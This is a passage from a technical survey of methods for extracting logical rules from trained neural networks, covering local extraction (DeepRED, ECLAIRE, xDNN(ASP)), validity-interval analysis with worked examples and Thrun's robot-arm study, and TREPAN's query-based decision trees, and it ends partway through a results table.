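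A simple bound shows when rounding is safe. If every hidden activation lies within δ of its rounded value, rounding changes the net input of the output unit by at most

δ × (sum of the absolute weights from the hidden units)

In the first example, δ is 0.4 and both weights are 1, so the net input can change by up to 0.8, while the true net input is only 0.1 below zero. Whether a unit counts as "nearly" on depends on its outgoing weights. With ten hidden units and weights of 5, activations within 0.05 of 0 or 1 can shift the net input by up to 2.5.

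A steeper activation function brings activations closer to 0 and 1, but it can change the network's answers. A logistic unit with activation 0.6 has a net input of about 0.41. If the function is five times as steep, the same net input gives 0.88. Two such activations add up to 1.77, which exceeds 1.3, so the output unit in the first example now turns on. The rule "on if h₁ and h₂ are on" is now correct, but only because the network has changed. In a deeper network, the next layer receives this altered activation. Thrun objected to local extraction partly because such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

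Allowing more than two values per unit reduces the error but gives the output rules more combinations to cover. With three values for each of ten hidden units, there are already 59,049. Each rule could instead have its own cut-offs, with conditions such as "h₁ above 0.7". But the border h₁ + h₂ = 1.3 is diagonal, so cut-offs on separate units can only approximate it in steps, as boxes did for two real-valued inputs.

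Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* describes a method by Benítez and colleagues that avoids rounding by turning each unit into a fuzzy rule, which can be partly true. The rule reproduces the unit exactly, but its condition is a statement about the unit's weighted sum, so the reader still has to interpret the weights.

Even in a very small network, trained units need not behave like switches. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, trained a network with two hidden layers to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Activations range from −1 to 1, and one unit in the second hidden layer has activations of −0.44 and −0.37 for the two input combinations in class 0, and −0.23 and 0.52 for the two in class 1. A cut-off between −0.37 and −0.23 separates the classes. Rounding to −1 or 1 would give one of the class 1 combinations the same value as both class 0 combinations,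 so a correct rule would also need the other unit in that layer.

### How rules multiply under substitution

Even if every unit's rules were exact, combining them could produce a description too long to use. Suppose three rules describe when the output is on, and each has three conditions on hidden units. Suppose also that each of those conditions has four rules, with three conditions each. Replacing each condition in one output rule with one of its four rules gives 4³ = 64 combinations, so the three output rules expand into 192 rules, each with nine conditions.

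If those nine conditions refer to another hidden layer of the same kind, each condition again has four rules. Each of the 192 combinations then expands into 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, which makes 50,331,648 in total, each with 27 conditions. The number of conditions per rule triples with each layer, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

These totals are upper limits, because many combinations are impossible or redundant. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, describe three simplifications that don't change what a set of rules implies. They remove rules that require something to be both true and false, repeated conditions within a rule, and rules that a more general rule already covers. If no rule contains "not", these steps always lead to the same, smallest possible set, but otherwise the result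 may not be unique or as small as possible. For example, "x₁ and x₂" and "not x₁ and x₂" together mean "x₂", but none of the simplifications combines them.

A program that only compares the wording of conditions also cannot detect some impossible combinations. The rule for people who are at least 60 but under 40 requires one input to be 1 and a different input to be 0, which is not a contradiction in terms of the network's inputs. The program can only reject the rule if it also has a description of how the inputs represent age. Simplifying after substitution may also come too late, because the program has to generate the combinations before it can discard them.

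Keeping the hidden conditions in the final description avoids this growth in the number of rules. The example with one hidden layer needs three output rules and four rules for each of nine hidden conditions, or 39 rules instead of 192. With two hidden layers, the total is 471 instead of about 50 million. The shorter description still implies the longer one, but to work out the answer for any input, the reader has to follow a chain of rules through hidden units that may have no meaning of their own.

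### Local extraction in deep networks

The first methods for networks with several hidden layers used decision trees instead of analysing weights. They build on CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto introduced in 2001 for networks with a single hidden layer. As Zilke explains, CRED runs the training examples through the network and fits a tree that predicts the output from the hidden activations. A branch might give the rule "if h₂ is above 0.5 and h₁ is at most 0.6, then class 1". For each condition in these rules, such as "h₂ is above 0.5", CRED fits another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the condition holds. It then replaces the conditions on hidden units with the corresponding conditions on inputs, which gives rules from inputs to classes.

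Zilke's own method, DeepRED, repeats this layer by layer and merges the results. An optional first step prunes inputs, which made the rules easier to understand in his tests. He tried DeepRED on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits or printed letters, solve two artificial problems, or determine whether an odd number of eight inputs are true. It did better on several of these tasks than a baseline that fits a tree directly to the network's answers. Intermediate results are especially useful for the eight-input task, as the count of 14 rules against 128 suggests. Some other runs never finished because they needed too much memory or time.

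ECLAIRE, which Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik introduced in 2021, avoids the chain of substitutions. For each hidden layer, it fits rules that predict the network's class directly from that layer's activations. For each of these rules, it then fits further rules that predict from the inputs whether the rule's whole condition holds, however many units it involves. If a layer has three rules and each requires four input rules, this gives 12 rules per hidden layer, compared with 192 from the first substitution above. The final rules refer only to inputs, so they do not explain how one layer depends on the one before it.

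All these methods lose the main advantage of treating each unit as a single-layer network, which is that the worst-case sum proves a rule from the weights for every possible input. A tree fitted to recorded activations describes only the examples run through the network. In Trieu and Son's small network, the tree-building program placed the cut-off at −0.37244028, the higher of the two activations for class 0. This is harmless with two Boolean inputs, because the training data contain all four cases, but with real-valued inputs new activations can fall between −0.37 and −0.23, where there are no examples to indicate the right class.

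Trieu and Son's system, xDNN(ASP), also fits trees layer by layer, but it keeps the hidden conditions as intermediate steps in a logic program. They report that the size of the program grows in proportion to that of the network. They concede that the program may still be too long to read, and suggest using it to find which inputs and hidden units are important.

They tested it on 1,000 artificial examples with ten inputs between 0 and 1, where the class depends only on whether exactly one of the first two inputs rounds to 1. In a second version, the class depends on whether an odd number of three inputs round to 1. For each version, the table gives the range over the five network designs they report, along with the accuracy of a decision tree they fitted directly to the data.

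| Inputs that determine the class | Network accuracy | Accuracy of extracted rules | Decision tree without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% | 84.4% |
| Three | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% | 52.3% |

The rules were much more accurate than the separate decision tree, which suggests that the hidden activations contain useful information that is hard to find in the inputs alone. But the gap in accuracy between the rules and the network grew as the problem got harder. The most accurate rule set for each version was 2.3 percentage points below the network when there were two relevant inputs and 8.5 points below when there were three.

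On the easier version, Trieu and Son also compared their system with DeepRED, ECLAIRE and a related method called REM-D. Their rules were the most accurate for all five designs. When they repeated the test with different parts of the data held out, ECLAIRE's accuracy varied from 99.5 percent in one run to about 65 percent in another. This is a reason to be cautious about ECLAIRE's reliability, but the networks had only one hidden layer, so the comparison does not test how well the methods work on deeper networks. Trieu and Son also chose both the data and the networks used to test their own system against the others.

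Their measure of fidelity is also weaker than it sounds, because it divides the accuracy of the rules by the accuracy of the network instead of counting how often the two agree. For the best design on the easier version, this gives 94.0/96.3, or about 98 percent. But the network was wrong on 3.7 percent of the test examples and the rules on 6 percent. If they never erred on the same example, they disagreed on 9.7 percent, so actual agreement is between 90.3 and 97.7 percent. For the best rules on the harder version, the same calculation gives a range of 75.3 to 91.5 percent.

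Trieu and Son scored each of the 128 hidden units by how often it appeared in the conclusions and conditions of the rules, and found that only a few mattered much. They then trained a network with ten hidden units on the harder version. It was 92.1 percent accurate, compared with 91.9 percent for the larger network, and the accuracy of the rules fell only from 83.4 to 82.8 percent.

### Combining units without losing validity

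Local extraction can be done without approximation. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues proved that their method is sound, meaning that every rule it extracts is valid. For what they call regular networks, it is also complete, meaning that the rules cover every input that the network assigns to the class.

Their proof depends on an ordering of the input vectors. Roughly speaking, a network is regular if each input variable can push the output in only one direction. Some input vectors are then at least as favourable to a class as others. If the network assigns a vector to class 1, it also assigns every more favourable vector to class 1, so one query can classify many vectors. As with a single-layer network, one can check a rule by setting every input the rule leaves free to its worst value and running the network once, even though the network has hidden units.

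A network that detects "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" is not regular, because x₁ can raise or lower the output. But every unit in it is regular, since each weight has a fixed sign. For non-regular networks, D'Avila Garcez and colleagues extract rules from regular parts of the network and combine them. The combined rules are valid, but in an earlier report on the method they note that they had to give up completeness. The rules may therefore leave some inputs undecided, even though the network always gives an answer.

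A cautious combination can miss valid rules, as it does for the output unit that turns on when h₁ + h₂ > 1.3. Suppose a hidden unit is "on" when its activation is at least 0.6. To be safe, the method must count each unit that is on as contributing only 0.6. The total is then 1.2, so the method cannot accept the rule "if h₁ and h₂ are on, the output is on". This avoids the error that came from rounding 0.6 up to 1. But when an input gives both hidden units an activation of 0.9, the sum is 1.8 and the output is on, yet the rules cannot be used to show this. To cover that input, the rules would have to record a guaranteed minimum for each activation, not only whether the unit is on.

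## Second approach: prove rules about the whole network with validity intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun looked for rules that link the inputs directly to a class, and used the weights only to prove them. He rejected rules for individual hidden units because in a distributed representation no single unit has a clear logical meaning.

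Thrun argued against requiring networks to be prepared for rule extraction, as KBANN does by building them from rules. He said this would exclude most existing networks, whose designers had given little thought to rules, and would discourage distributed representations. Researchers often credit these representations for networks' ability to handle new cases, though Thrun did not test that claim.

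For networks with hidden layers, intervals are a weaker substitute for the worst-case sum because they give only a lower bound on the output, and the true minimum may be higher.

### Passing intervals forward once

Stephen Gallant had already designed a test of this kind. According to Craven, Gallant considered only short rules, as Saito and Nakano did, but his test avoids their error by giving the free inputs their whole range at once:

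1. Set each input that the rule fixes to its required value, and give every other input the interval from 0 to 1.
2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the lowest and highest possible net input. The lowest combines positive weights with the lower ends of the incoming intervals and negative weights with the upper ends. The highest does the reverse.
3. Apply the activation function to both values to get an interval for the unit's activation.
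4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and accept the rule if the whole output interval lies on the right side of the threshold.

In a single-layer network, the lower end of the output interval is the worst-case sum. With hidden layers, the test still never accepts an invalid rule, because every possible activation lies inside its interval. But it can reject valid rules, because it combines the worst value of each hidden unit even if no input produces those values together.

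A small network shows the problem. It has two inputs and three hidden units with the logistic activation function σ:

h₁ = σ(10x₁ − 5)
h₂ = σ(10x₂ − 4)
h₃ = σ(6 − 10x₂)

The network gives class 1 when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1.5 is above zero. When x₂ is true, h₂ is 0.998 and h₃ is 0.018. When x₂ is false, the values swap. One of the two units is therefore always on, and the rule "if x₁, then class 1" is valid.

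Gallant's test rejects this rule. With x₁ true, h₁ is 0.993, and with x₂ free, h₂ and h₃ each range from 0.018 to 0.998. The lowest net input of the output unit is then 0.993 + 0.018 + 0.018 − 1.5, or about −0.47. To reach it, x₂ would have to be false for h₂ and true for h₃ at the same time. If the rule also requires x₂ to be true, or requires it to be false, the net input is 0.51 and the test accepts the rule. A search with this test therefore returns two rules with two conditions each, where one rule with one condition would do. Craven says the weakness of Gallant's method is that it may miss maximally general rules and return narrower ones.

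### How validity-interval analysis narrows the intervals

Validity-interval analysis (VIA) can start with limits on any unit, including the output, and passes information backwards as well as forwards. Each unit's activation must lie within its validity interval, which runs from 0 to 1 if nothing is known about the unit. A set of intervals is consistent if some input produces activations inside all of them. VIA repeatedly cuts off values that cannot occur, and if an interval becomes empty, the set was inconsistent.

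VIA makes these cuts with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. A unit's net input is a linear function of the activations that feed it, but its own activation isn't, so VIA converts each limit on an activation into a limit on the net input by inverting the activation function. For the logistic function, an activation a corresponds to the net input ln(a/(1 − a)), so an activation between 0.2 and 0.9 means a net input between −1.39 and 2.20. Limits of 0 and 1 become minus and plus infinity, which impose no constraint. The conversion loses no information because the logistic function always rises with the net input.

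Take one layer of weights, which connects a group of units P to the next group S. Let lₖ and uₖ be the lower and upper limits on the activation aₖ of a unit in P, and let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the converted limits on the net input of a unit in S. The constraints are

lₖ ≤ aₖ ≤ uₖ for every unit k in P

Lᵢ ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖaₖ + θᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every unit i in S

All of them are linear in the activations aₖ. VIA uses them in two phases:

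1. In the forward phase, it finds the lowest and highest net input of each unit in S under all the constraints, and applies the activation function to both. If a resulting limit is tighter than the old one, it replaces the old one.
2. In the backward phase, it finds the lowest and highest activation of each unit in P under the same constraints, and again keeps any tighter limit.

VIA then does the same for the other layers of weights. One pass over all the layers is called a sweep, and VIA repeats the sweeps until the limits stop changing. The process converges because the limits can only tighten. Thrun notes that the method also applies to networks that are not strictly layered and to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, although he did not examine those.

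The forward phase can give tighter limits than Gallant's pass because a limit on one unit in S can affect another. In the small network, suppose h₂ is at most 0.489. Then x₂ is at most 0.395, so the net input of h₃ is at least 2.05 and its activation is at least 0.885. Gallant's test has no limit on h₂ to start from, so it only limits h₃ to between 0.018 and 0.998.

*On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (Maire, 2000) showed that one run is always enough for a network with a single layer of weights. Each linear program already uses every constraint in the layer, and removing impossible values leaves the set of possible ones unchanged, so a second run can't narrow the intervals further. With several layers, narrowing the intervals in one layer can allow further narrowing in the next, and Maire found that VIA converges at an exponential rate on average for these networks.

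### Assuming the opposite of the rule

Suppose a network gives class 1 when its output activation exceeds 0.5, and the candidate rule is that every input in a certain box gets class 1. VIA starts with the box as the input intervals and adds the negation of the rule's conclusion, which is an output activation between 0 and 0.5. If the resulting set of intervals is inconsistent, no input in the box gets class 0, so the rule is valid.

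In the small network, if the conclusion of "if x₁, then class 1" is false, then h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is at most 1.5. Since h₁ is 0.993, h₂ and h₃ together are at most 0.507. Each is at least 0.018, so neither can exceed 0.489, and their net inputs can be at most −0.045. For h₂, the net input is 10x₂ − 4, so x₂ is at most 0.395. For h₃, it is 6 − 10x₂, so x₂ is at least 0.605. No value of x₂ satisfies both conditions, which proves the rule that Gallant's test rejected.

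For a rule with a box condition, VIA differs from Gallant's forward pass only because it makes an assumption about the output. Without that assumption, it would find exactly the same intervals, because the intervals of the hidden units would follow from those of the inputs, and passing them back would not narrow the input intervals.

A proof by VIA can be trusted because no step can remove a real counterexample. Suppose an input inside the box gets class 0. The activations it produces lie inside the starting intervals, and they satisfy the linear constraints in every layer because those constraints use the network's own weights. The lowest value that a linear program finds for a unit therefore can't be above that unit's activation, and the highest can't be below it. The counterexample stays within the intervals however many sweeps VIA makes. If an interval becomes empty, or a linear program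 has no solution, there was no counterexample. This argument holds for a network of any size, trained in any way, as long as the linear programs are solved correctly.

If VIA stops without a contradiction, the rule may still be valid. The remaining intervals may contain a real counterexample, or only combinations of activations that no input produces. VIA treats each layer of weights separately and passes only intervals between them, so it can leave such combinations in place and fail to prove some valid rules. A user can run the network on inputs from the remaining input box, and a single input with class 0 shows that the rule is invalid. If none turns up, the question stays open for that box, but VIA has proved the rule for the rest of the original box.

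Two later papers describe VIA incorrectly. Lal and Mithal (2022) write in *NN2Rules* that VIA concludes that "the rule being verified is false" when a linear program has no solution. In fact, this result shows that the rule's negation is false, so the rule is valid. They also group VIA with methods that treat the network as a closed box, although every constraint in VIA contains the network's weights. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999) write in *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons* that convergence without a contradiction proves the intervals consistent. This is true for one layer of weights, where the linear programs are exact, but not for a network with hidden layers.

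### Two identical hidden units

In the small network, VIA found the contradiction in its first backward step. Another example shows why it may need several sweeps. A network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that copy it, so h₁ = h₂ = x. No unit has a squashing function, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and the network gives class 1 when y is above zero. The two copies cancel, so y is always 0.1 and every input gets class 1.

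Gallant's forward pass gives each hidden unit the interval from 0 to 1. The output is lowest when h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and highest when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so its interval runs from −0.9 to 1.1 and proves nothing.

VIA assumes that y is at most 0, which means that h₂ is at least 0.1 higher than h₁. Since h₂ can't exceed 1, h₁ can't exceed 0.9. Since h₁ can't be below 0, h₂ can't be below 0.1. Both units equal x, so x has to satisfy both limits and must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Both hidden units now have this narrower interval too, and the next sweep repeats the argument from there:

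| Sweep | h₁ after the output constraint | h₂ after the output constraint | x at the end of the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 |

Each sweep cuts 0.1 from each end of the interval for x. After five sweeps, only x = 0.5 remains. Both hidden activations are then 0.5 and y is 0.1, which contradicts the assumption that y is at most 0. VIA has therefore proved that every input gets class 1. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, the same proof would take fifty sweeps.

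The proof is slow because the constraints for the output's weights don't include the fact that h₁ and h₂ are equal. They allow h₁ = 0.3 with h₂ = 0.7, for example. The weights from the input rule out this pair, but VIA passes their information on only as one interval for each unit. VIA's linear programs do combine hidden units when a constraint from the next layer links them, as the assumption about y links h₁ and h₂ here, but they lose the connection between hidden units that depend on the same inputs. Craven and Shavlik say that VIA, like Gallant's test, assumes that the hidden units in a layer act independently, which is therefore only partly accurate for VIA.

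### Conditions other than boxes

Linear programming accepts any linear constraint, so VIA isn't limited to rules that give each input its own interval. It can test oblique rules directly, and Craven notes that Thrun also used it to test M-of-N rules. The condition "at least two of x₁, x₂ and not x₃", for instance, becomes

x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 2

With inputs of 0 and 1, this inequality holds exactly when at least two of the three conditions are true. But a linear program also allows values in between, such as x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.7 and x₃ = 0.3. VIA therefore has to prove the rule for inputs that never occur, and may fail to prove a rule that is valid for all true-or-false inputs.

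Linear constraints also help when a network has several output units and predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation. If all output units have the same increasing activation function, VIA can compare their net inputs, as in the single-layer case. To prove that every input in a box gets class A, it refutes the assumption that another class's net input is at least as high as A's, and does this for each other class. Gallant's test can only compare the two output intervals, so it fails whenever they overlap, even if A's activation is higher for every input in the box.

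### Finding rules to prove

VIA tests rules but doesn't generate them, so it needs a search procedure. For networks with real-valued inputs, Thrun searched from specific to general rules. The search starts from a single input, such as a training example, and runs the network to find its class. This gives a valid rule that covers only one point. The search then widens the input intervals by small amounts and uses VIA to check that every input in the larger box still gets that class. In Craven's illustration, a rule that requires x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8 might be widened to allow x₁ between 0.3 and 0.5.

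The rule depends on the order in which the intervals grow. Take the earlier unit that gives class 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and start from the input (0.9, 0.4). Both upper limits can rise to 1. Lowering the lower limit on x₁ as far as possible first gives the rule "x₁ above 0.6 and x₂ at least 0.4", which covers 24 percent of the input square. Lowering the limit on x₂ first gives "x₁ at least 0.9 and x₂ above 0.1", which covers 9 percent. Neither box can grow further, so a search that only enlarges boxes can stop at a narrow rule even when every proof succeeds.

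The search from general to specific keeps a list of statements that VIA hasn't proved, starting with "everything is in class C" and "nothing is in class C". If VIA proves a statement about a box, the search removes both that statement and its opposite from the list. If VIA fails, the search splits the box into smaller ones and adds statements about those. When the list is empty, the search ends and the proved rules cover every input.

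With n Boolean inputs, this search always ends, at the latest when each box contains a single input, but that may take 2ⁿ boxes. According to Craven, Thrun used the search for discrete inputs and described no search for problems that mix discrete and real-valued inputs. With real-valued inputs, the search may never end. For example, if it divides the square for x₁ + x₂ > 1 into quarters, the upper right quarter belongs to class 1 and the lower left to class 0, except for inputs exactly on the border. The other two quarters contain both classes, so the search has to divide them again. Each round halves the undecided area, so after ten rounds there are 2,046 proved boxes and about 0.1 percent of the square is still undecided.

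Splitting also helps when VIA, or Gallant's simpler test, can't prove a valid rule for a large box. A smaller input box gives narrower intervals for the hidden units, so fewer impossible combinations remain. In the network with two identical hidden units, a single forward pass proves class 1 for any interval of x narrower than 0.1, and eleven such intervals cover the whole range. The drawback is that this takes eleven rules instead of one that applies to every input.

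Candidate rules can also come from a decision tree. Thrun suggests fitting one to the network's training data and checking its rules with VIA. The tree may be wrong about the network, but VIA would accept only rules that hold for every possible input, which would avoid the weakness of rules fitted to recorded examples. However, a tree fitted to the data won't necessarily divide the inputs into large boxes on which the network always gives one class.

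### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a five-joint robot arm mounted on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the tip of the arm into the table and damage the robot. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict the tip's three position coordinates and its angle to the table. A combination of joint angles is "safe" if the tip's predicted height isn't below the table, and "unsafe" otherwise.

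The paper gives the network four input units, five hidden units and four output units. The number of inputs is probably a misprint for five, because the arm has five joints and the paper elsewhere describes a five-dimensional input space and a rule that starts with limits on five angles.

Thrun used the specific-to-general search. Whenever a random combination of joint angles wasn't covered by an earlier rule, it became the starting point for a new one. One starting point had joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees, and led to the rule

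if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then safe

A box in five dimensions has ten limits, and the search removed eight of them. The remaining two still guarantee the network's answer for 17.1 percent of all joint-angle combinations, whatever the other three angles are.

The table of results gives averages for the safe and unsafe rules together:

| Rules extracted | Average share of the space covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them together |
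|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

According to the paper's text, 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average. This conflicts with the table, where ten rules cover 30.2 percent and a hundred cover less than half. If the table is right, covering half of the space takes between 100 and 1,000 rules, which is a much less impressive result.

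The rules also overlap heavily. The first ten cover 9.79 percent each, which would add up to 97.9 percent if they didn't overlap, but together they cover only 30.2 percent. With all 10,000 rules, each covered combination satisfies about 40 of them on average. Each new rule starts from an uncovered point, but most of the box grown from that point may lie in regions that earlier rules already cover. A reader who wanted a short description could probably discard many of these rules, though Thrun doesn't report trying this.

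Later rules added much less coverage. The first ten added about 3 percentage points each, while the last 9,000 added 22.8 points in total, or about 0.0025 points each. Thrun observed that rules were large when they started well inside a class and small when they started near the border, where the tip of the arm is close to the table. Since that border is curved, no finite number of boxes can cover the whole space. The undecided 15.6 percent is concentrated near the border, where small changes in the angles matter most. An operator can still use the rules for a safety check by treating every undecided combination as unsafe, although this forbids some harmless movements.

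A proved rule describes only the network's predictions, which can be wrong. "Safe" means that the network predicts a tip position at or above the table. Thrun calls the network's model of the arm "considerably accurate" but gives no error figure. To guarantee that the real arm avoids the table, one would need a limit on the network's error and a proof that the predicted height exceeds the table by more than that limit. VIA could prove this margin by using a higher threshold for the output, which would make the proved boxes smaller.

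### Other tests of the method

Thrun also reports that VIA extracted compact and correct rules from published networks for the MONK's problems, a set of artificial classification tasks with known answers, but the paper gives no figures.

McGarry and colleagues compared VIA on multilayer networks with a much simpler method for radial basis function networks. Each hidden unit in these networks responds only to inputs near a particular centre. The method turns each unit into one box rule without search or proof, computing the rule's limits from the position of the centre and the width of the region around it.

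The two datasets were Fisher's iris data, which describe three species of flower by the length and width of their sepals and petals, and a version of "exactly one of two inputs is true" with noise added to make the inputs continuous. On the noisy two-input problem, VIA led to four rules for the multilayer network, as one would expect if each corner of the input square has its own box. The radial basis function network needed more rules than the multilayer network on this problem but fewer on the iris data.

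The multilayer networks needed fewer hidden units, but this didn't indicate how many rules the search would find. McGarry and colleagues also thought the search had probably missed rules near the curved parts of the border, and they expected this problem to grow with more complex data. This agrees with Thrun's experience on the robot arm. The comparison used only two small datasets, so it can't show which kind of network generally gives shorter rule sets.

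The simpler method for radial basis function networks is not certain to find all valid rules or to cover the entire input space, although McGarry and colleagues say it is and count this as an advantage of these networks. The network's output is a weighted sum over all its hidden units, so a box around one centre may contain inputs that the network assigns to another class. Inputs far from every centre may fall outside all the boxes. The method produces a rule for every hidden unit but doesn't prove any of them, whereas each rule that VIA accepts has no counterexample.

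### The limits that Thrun stated

Thrun says speed is one limitation. A proof takes many runs of linear programming, each of which can be slow, and a search may need very many proofs. In his experiments VIA converged reasonably fast, and he reports extracting rules from larger networks in acceptable time. He also refers to a more efficient search by Craven and Shavlik that could supply VIA with candidate rules.

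The rules are also limited in form. Their conditions have to be linear, and the robot-arm rules use only boxes, which fit curved or diagonal borders badly. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, later addressed this by starting from a region of outputs and working back to the inputs that produce it. He represented these inputs as a union of polyhedra, regions with flat faces at any angle, and reported that the method can make the fidelity of the rules arbitrarily high. But describing a polyhedron takes a list of conditions on weighted sums of the inputs, which the reader again has to interpret.

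Thrun also acknowledges that VIA can miss correct rules because it treats each layer of weights separately. A method that considers several layers at once could replace linear programming. For the two identical hidden units, it would substitute x for both activations and find that y is always 0.1, without any sweeps. But in a network with sigmoid units the problem would no longer be linear, and Thrun warns that efficient methods for non-linear problems may produce rules that don't describe the network accurately. For example, such a method might search a box for the lowest output, stop at 0.6, and miss an input with an output of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it would accept an invalid rule. Linear programming avoids this error because it always finds the lowest value its constraints allow.

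Thrun nevertheless considered VIA promising for deep networks, because any rule it proves is exact regardless of the network's size. But his robot-arm network had only one hidden layer of five units, so the experiment gives little indication of how many useful rules VIA could prove in a deep network.

Thrun's broadest doubt was whether any technique would ever translate arbitrary networks accurately into compact sets of rules. He suggested that a complex network may be its own best description. His robot-arm results give this view some support, since even for a network with five hidden units, 10,000 proved rules left almost a sixth of the input space undecided.

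## Third approach: query the network and fit rules to its answers

Query-based methods run the network on many inputs, record the class it gives to each, and fit rules or a decision tree to the results. This gives up exactness to keep the description compact.

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through candidate rules. A learning program usually has few labelled examples, because someone has to label each one, for instance by diagnosing a patient or studying a DNA sequence. But if the aim is to learn the network's behaviour, the network can label any input in a single run. The supply of examples is then practically unlimited, and the program can query the network for more wherever it needs them.

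An extra hidden layer adds slightly to the computation each query needs, but this approach doesn't have to combine rules from individual units or pass intervals from layer to layer. The rule set may still be long, as with the 128 rules for testing whether an odd number of eight inputs are on.

### Dropping conditions from a sampled input

The 1994 method draws an input and queries the network for its class. If no existing rule covers the input, the method writes a new rule that fixes every feature at its value in that input. It then goes through the conditions one at a time, dropping each one if a test confirms that every input covered by the shorter rule still gets the same class.

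For example, Craven's five-input unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias −9. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the first rule has five conditions: x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₄ and not x₅. Without x₁ the lowest net input is −1, so x₁ stays. Without x₂ it is 1, so x₂ is dropped. Testing the rest in order keeps x₃, drops "not x₄" and keeps "not x₅". The result after five tests is "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅", one of the unit's three maximally general rules. One pass is enough because a necessary condition stays necessary as the rule is extended to cover more inputs.

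The test in this method is a "subset query", which checks whether all the inputs in a region belong to one class. This is the same as checking a rule, and Craven notes that validity-interval analysis (VIA) could do it for multilayer networks. The second and third approaches can therefore be combined. In the small network for which VIA proved "if x₁, then class 1", the method could start from the input with both x₁ and x₂ true and use VIA to drop x₂. With Gallant's forward pass as the test, the method would keep both conditions.

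Craven later switched to "membership queries", each of which returns the class of one input. They take less computation than subset queries and work with almost any classifier. He was also concerned that the available methods for answering subset queries might confirm only very narrow rules.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used membership queries in TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree. A tree gives a class for every input, whereas a growing list of rules makes it increasingly hard to find the inputs that no rule covers. Craven's thesis describes a slightly later version, which works as follows:

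1. Label the training examples with the classes that the network gives them, including its mistakes.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf, and keep a queue of leaves that could be split.
3. Take the leaf where a split could improve fidelity most. If too few training examples reach it, draw extra inputs that would reach it and have the network label them.
4. Find the test that best separates the classes at this leaf, and try to extend it to an M-of-N test.
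5. Create a leaf for each outcome of the test, and add it to the queue unless its inputs all seem to belong to one class.
6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

In step 3, TREPAN picks the leaf with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those on which the leaf and the network disagree. A leaf with 40 percent of the inputs and 5 percent disagreement scores 0.02. One with 10 percent of the inputs and 30 percent disagreement scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits it first. Because of this "best-first" order, even a small tree contains the most useful splits.

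The extra inputs keep the tree from running out of examples near the bottom, a common problem with decision trees. In the thesis, TREPAN considers at least 10,000 inputs at each node. If only 40 training examples reach a node, it draws another 9,960 inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node.

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. For real-valued features, it smooths these frequencies by placing a small bell curve around each observed value. Drawing features separately can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a very tall person with the weight of a small child. TREPAN partly corrects this by re-estimating the frequencies from the training examples at a node if they differ significantly from those higher in the tree. After a split on height, for example, it can base the weights it draws for tall people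 on those of tall people in the training data.

TREPAN searches for an M-of-N test by starting with the best single condition and adding others, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, adding x₂ to "x₁" gives "at least one of x₁ and x₂" or "both x₁ and x₂". TREPAN keeps the two best candidates at each step and rejects additions that barely change how the test divides the inputs. It never uses a feature in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be computationally hard.

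A leaf can be final even if the network classifies some of its inputs differently. In the conference paper, TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when it is 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the leaf's inputs have the same class. By the approximate formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs of one class and none of any other are enough, though an exact calculation gives 59.

### How well the trees matched their networks

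Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks: finding protein-coding regions in DNA, diagnosing heart disease, predicting the stress in English words, recognising promoters, diagnosing telephone faults, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, C4.5 learned trees directly from the data. The last two columns give the average number of tests per tree. The figures in brackets are the total number of conditions in TREPAN's tests.

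| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN tests (conditions) | C4.5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 (70.5) | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 (24.4) | 15.5 |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 (68.8) | 87.8 |
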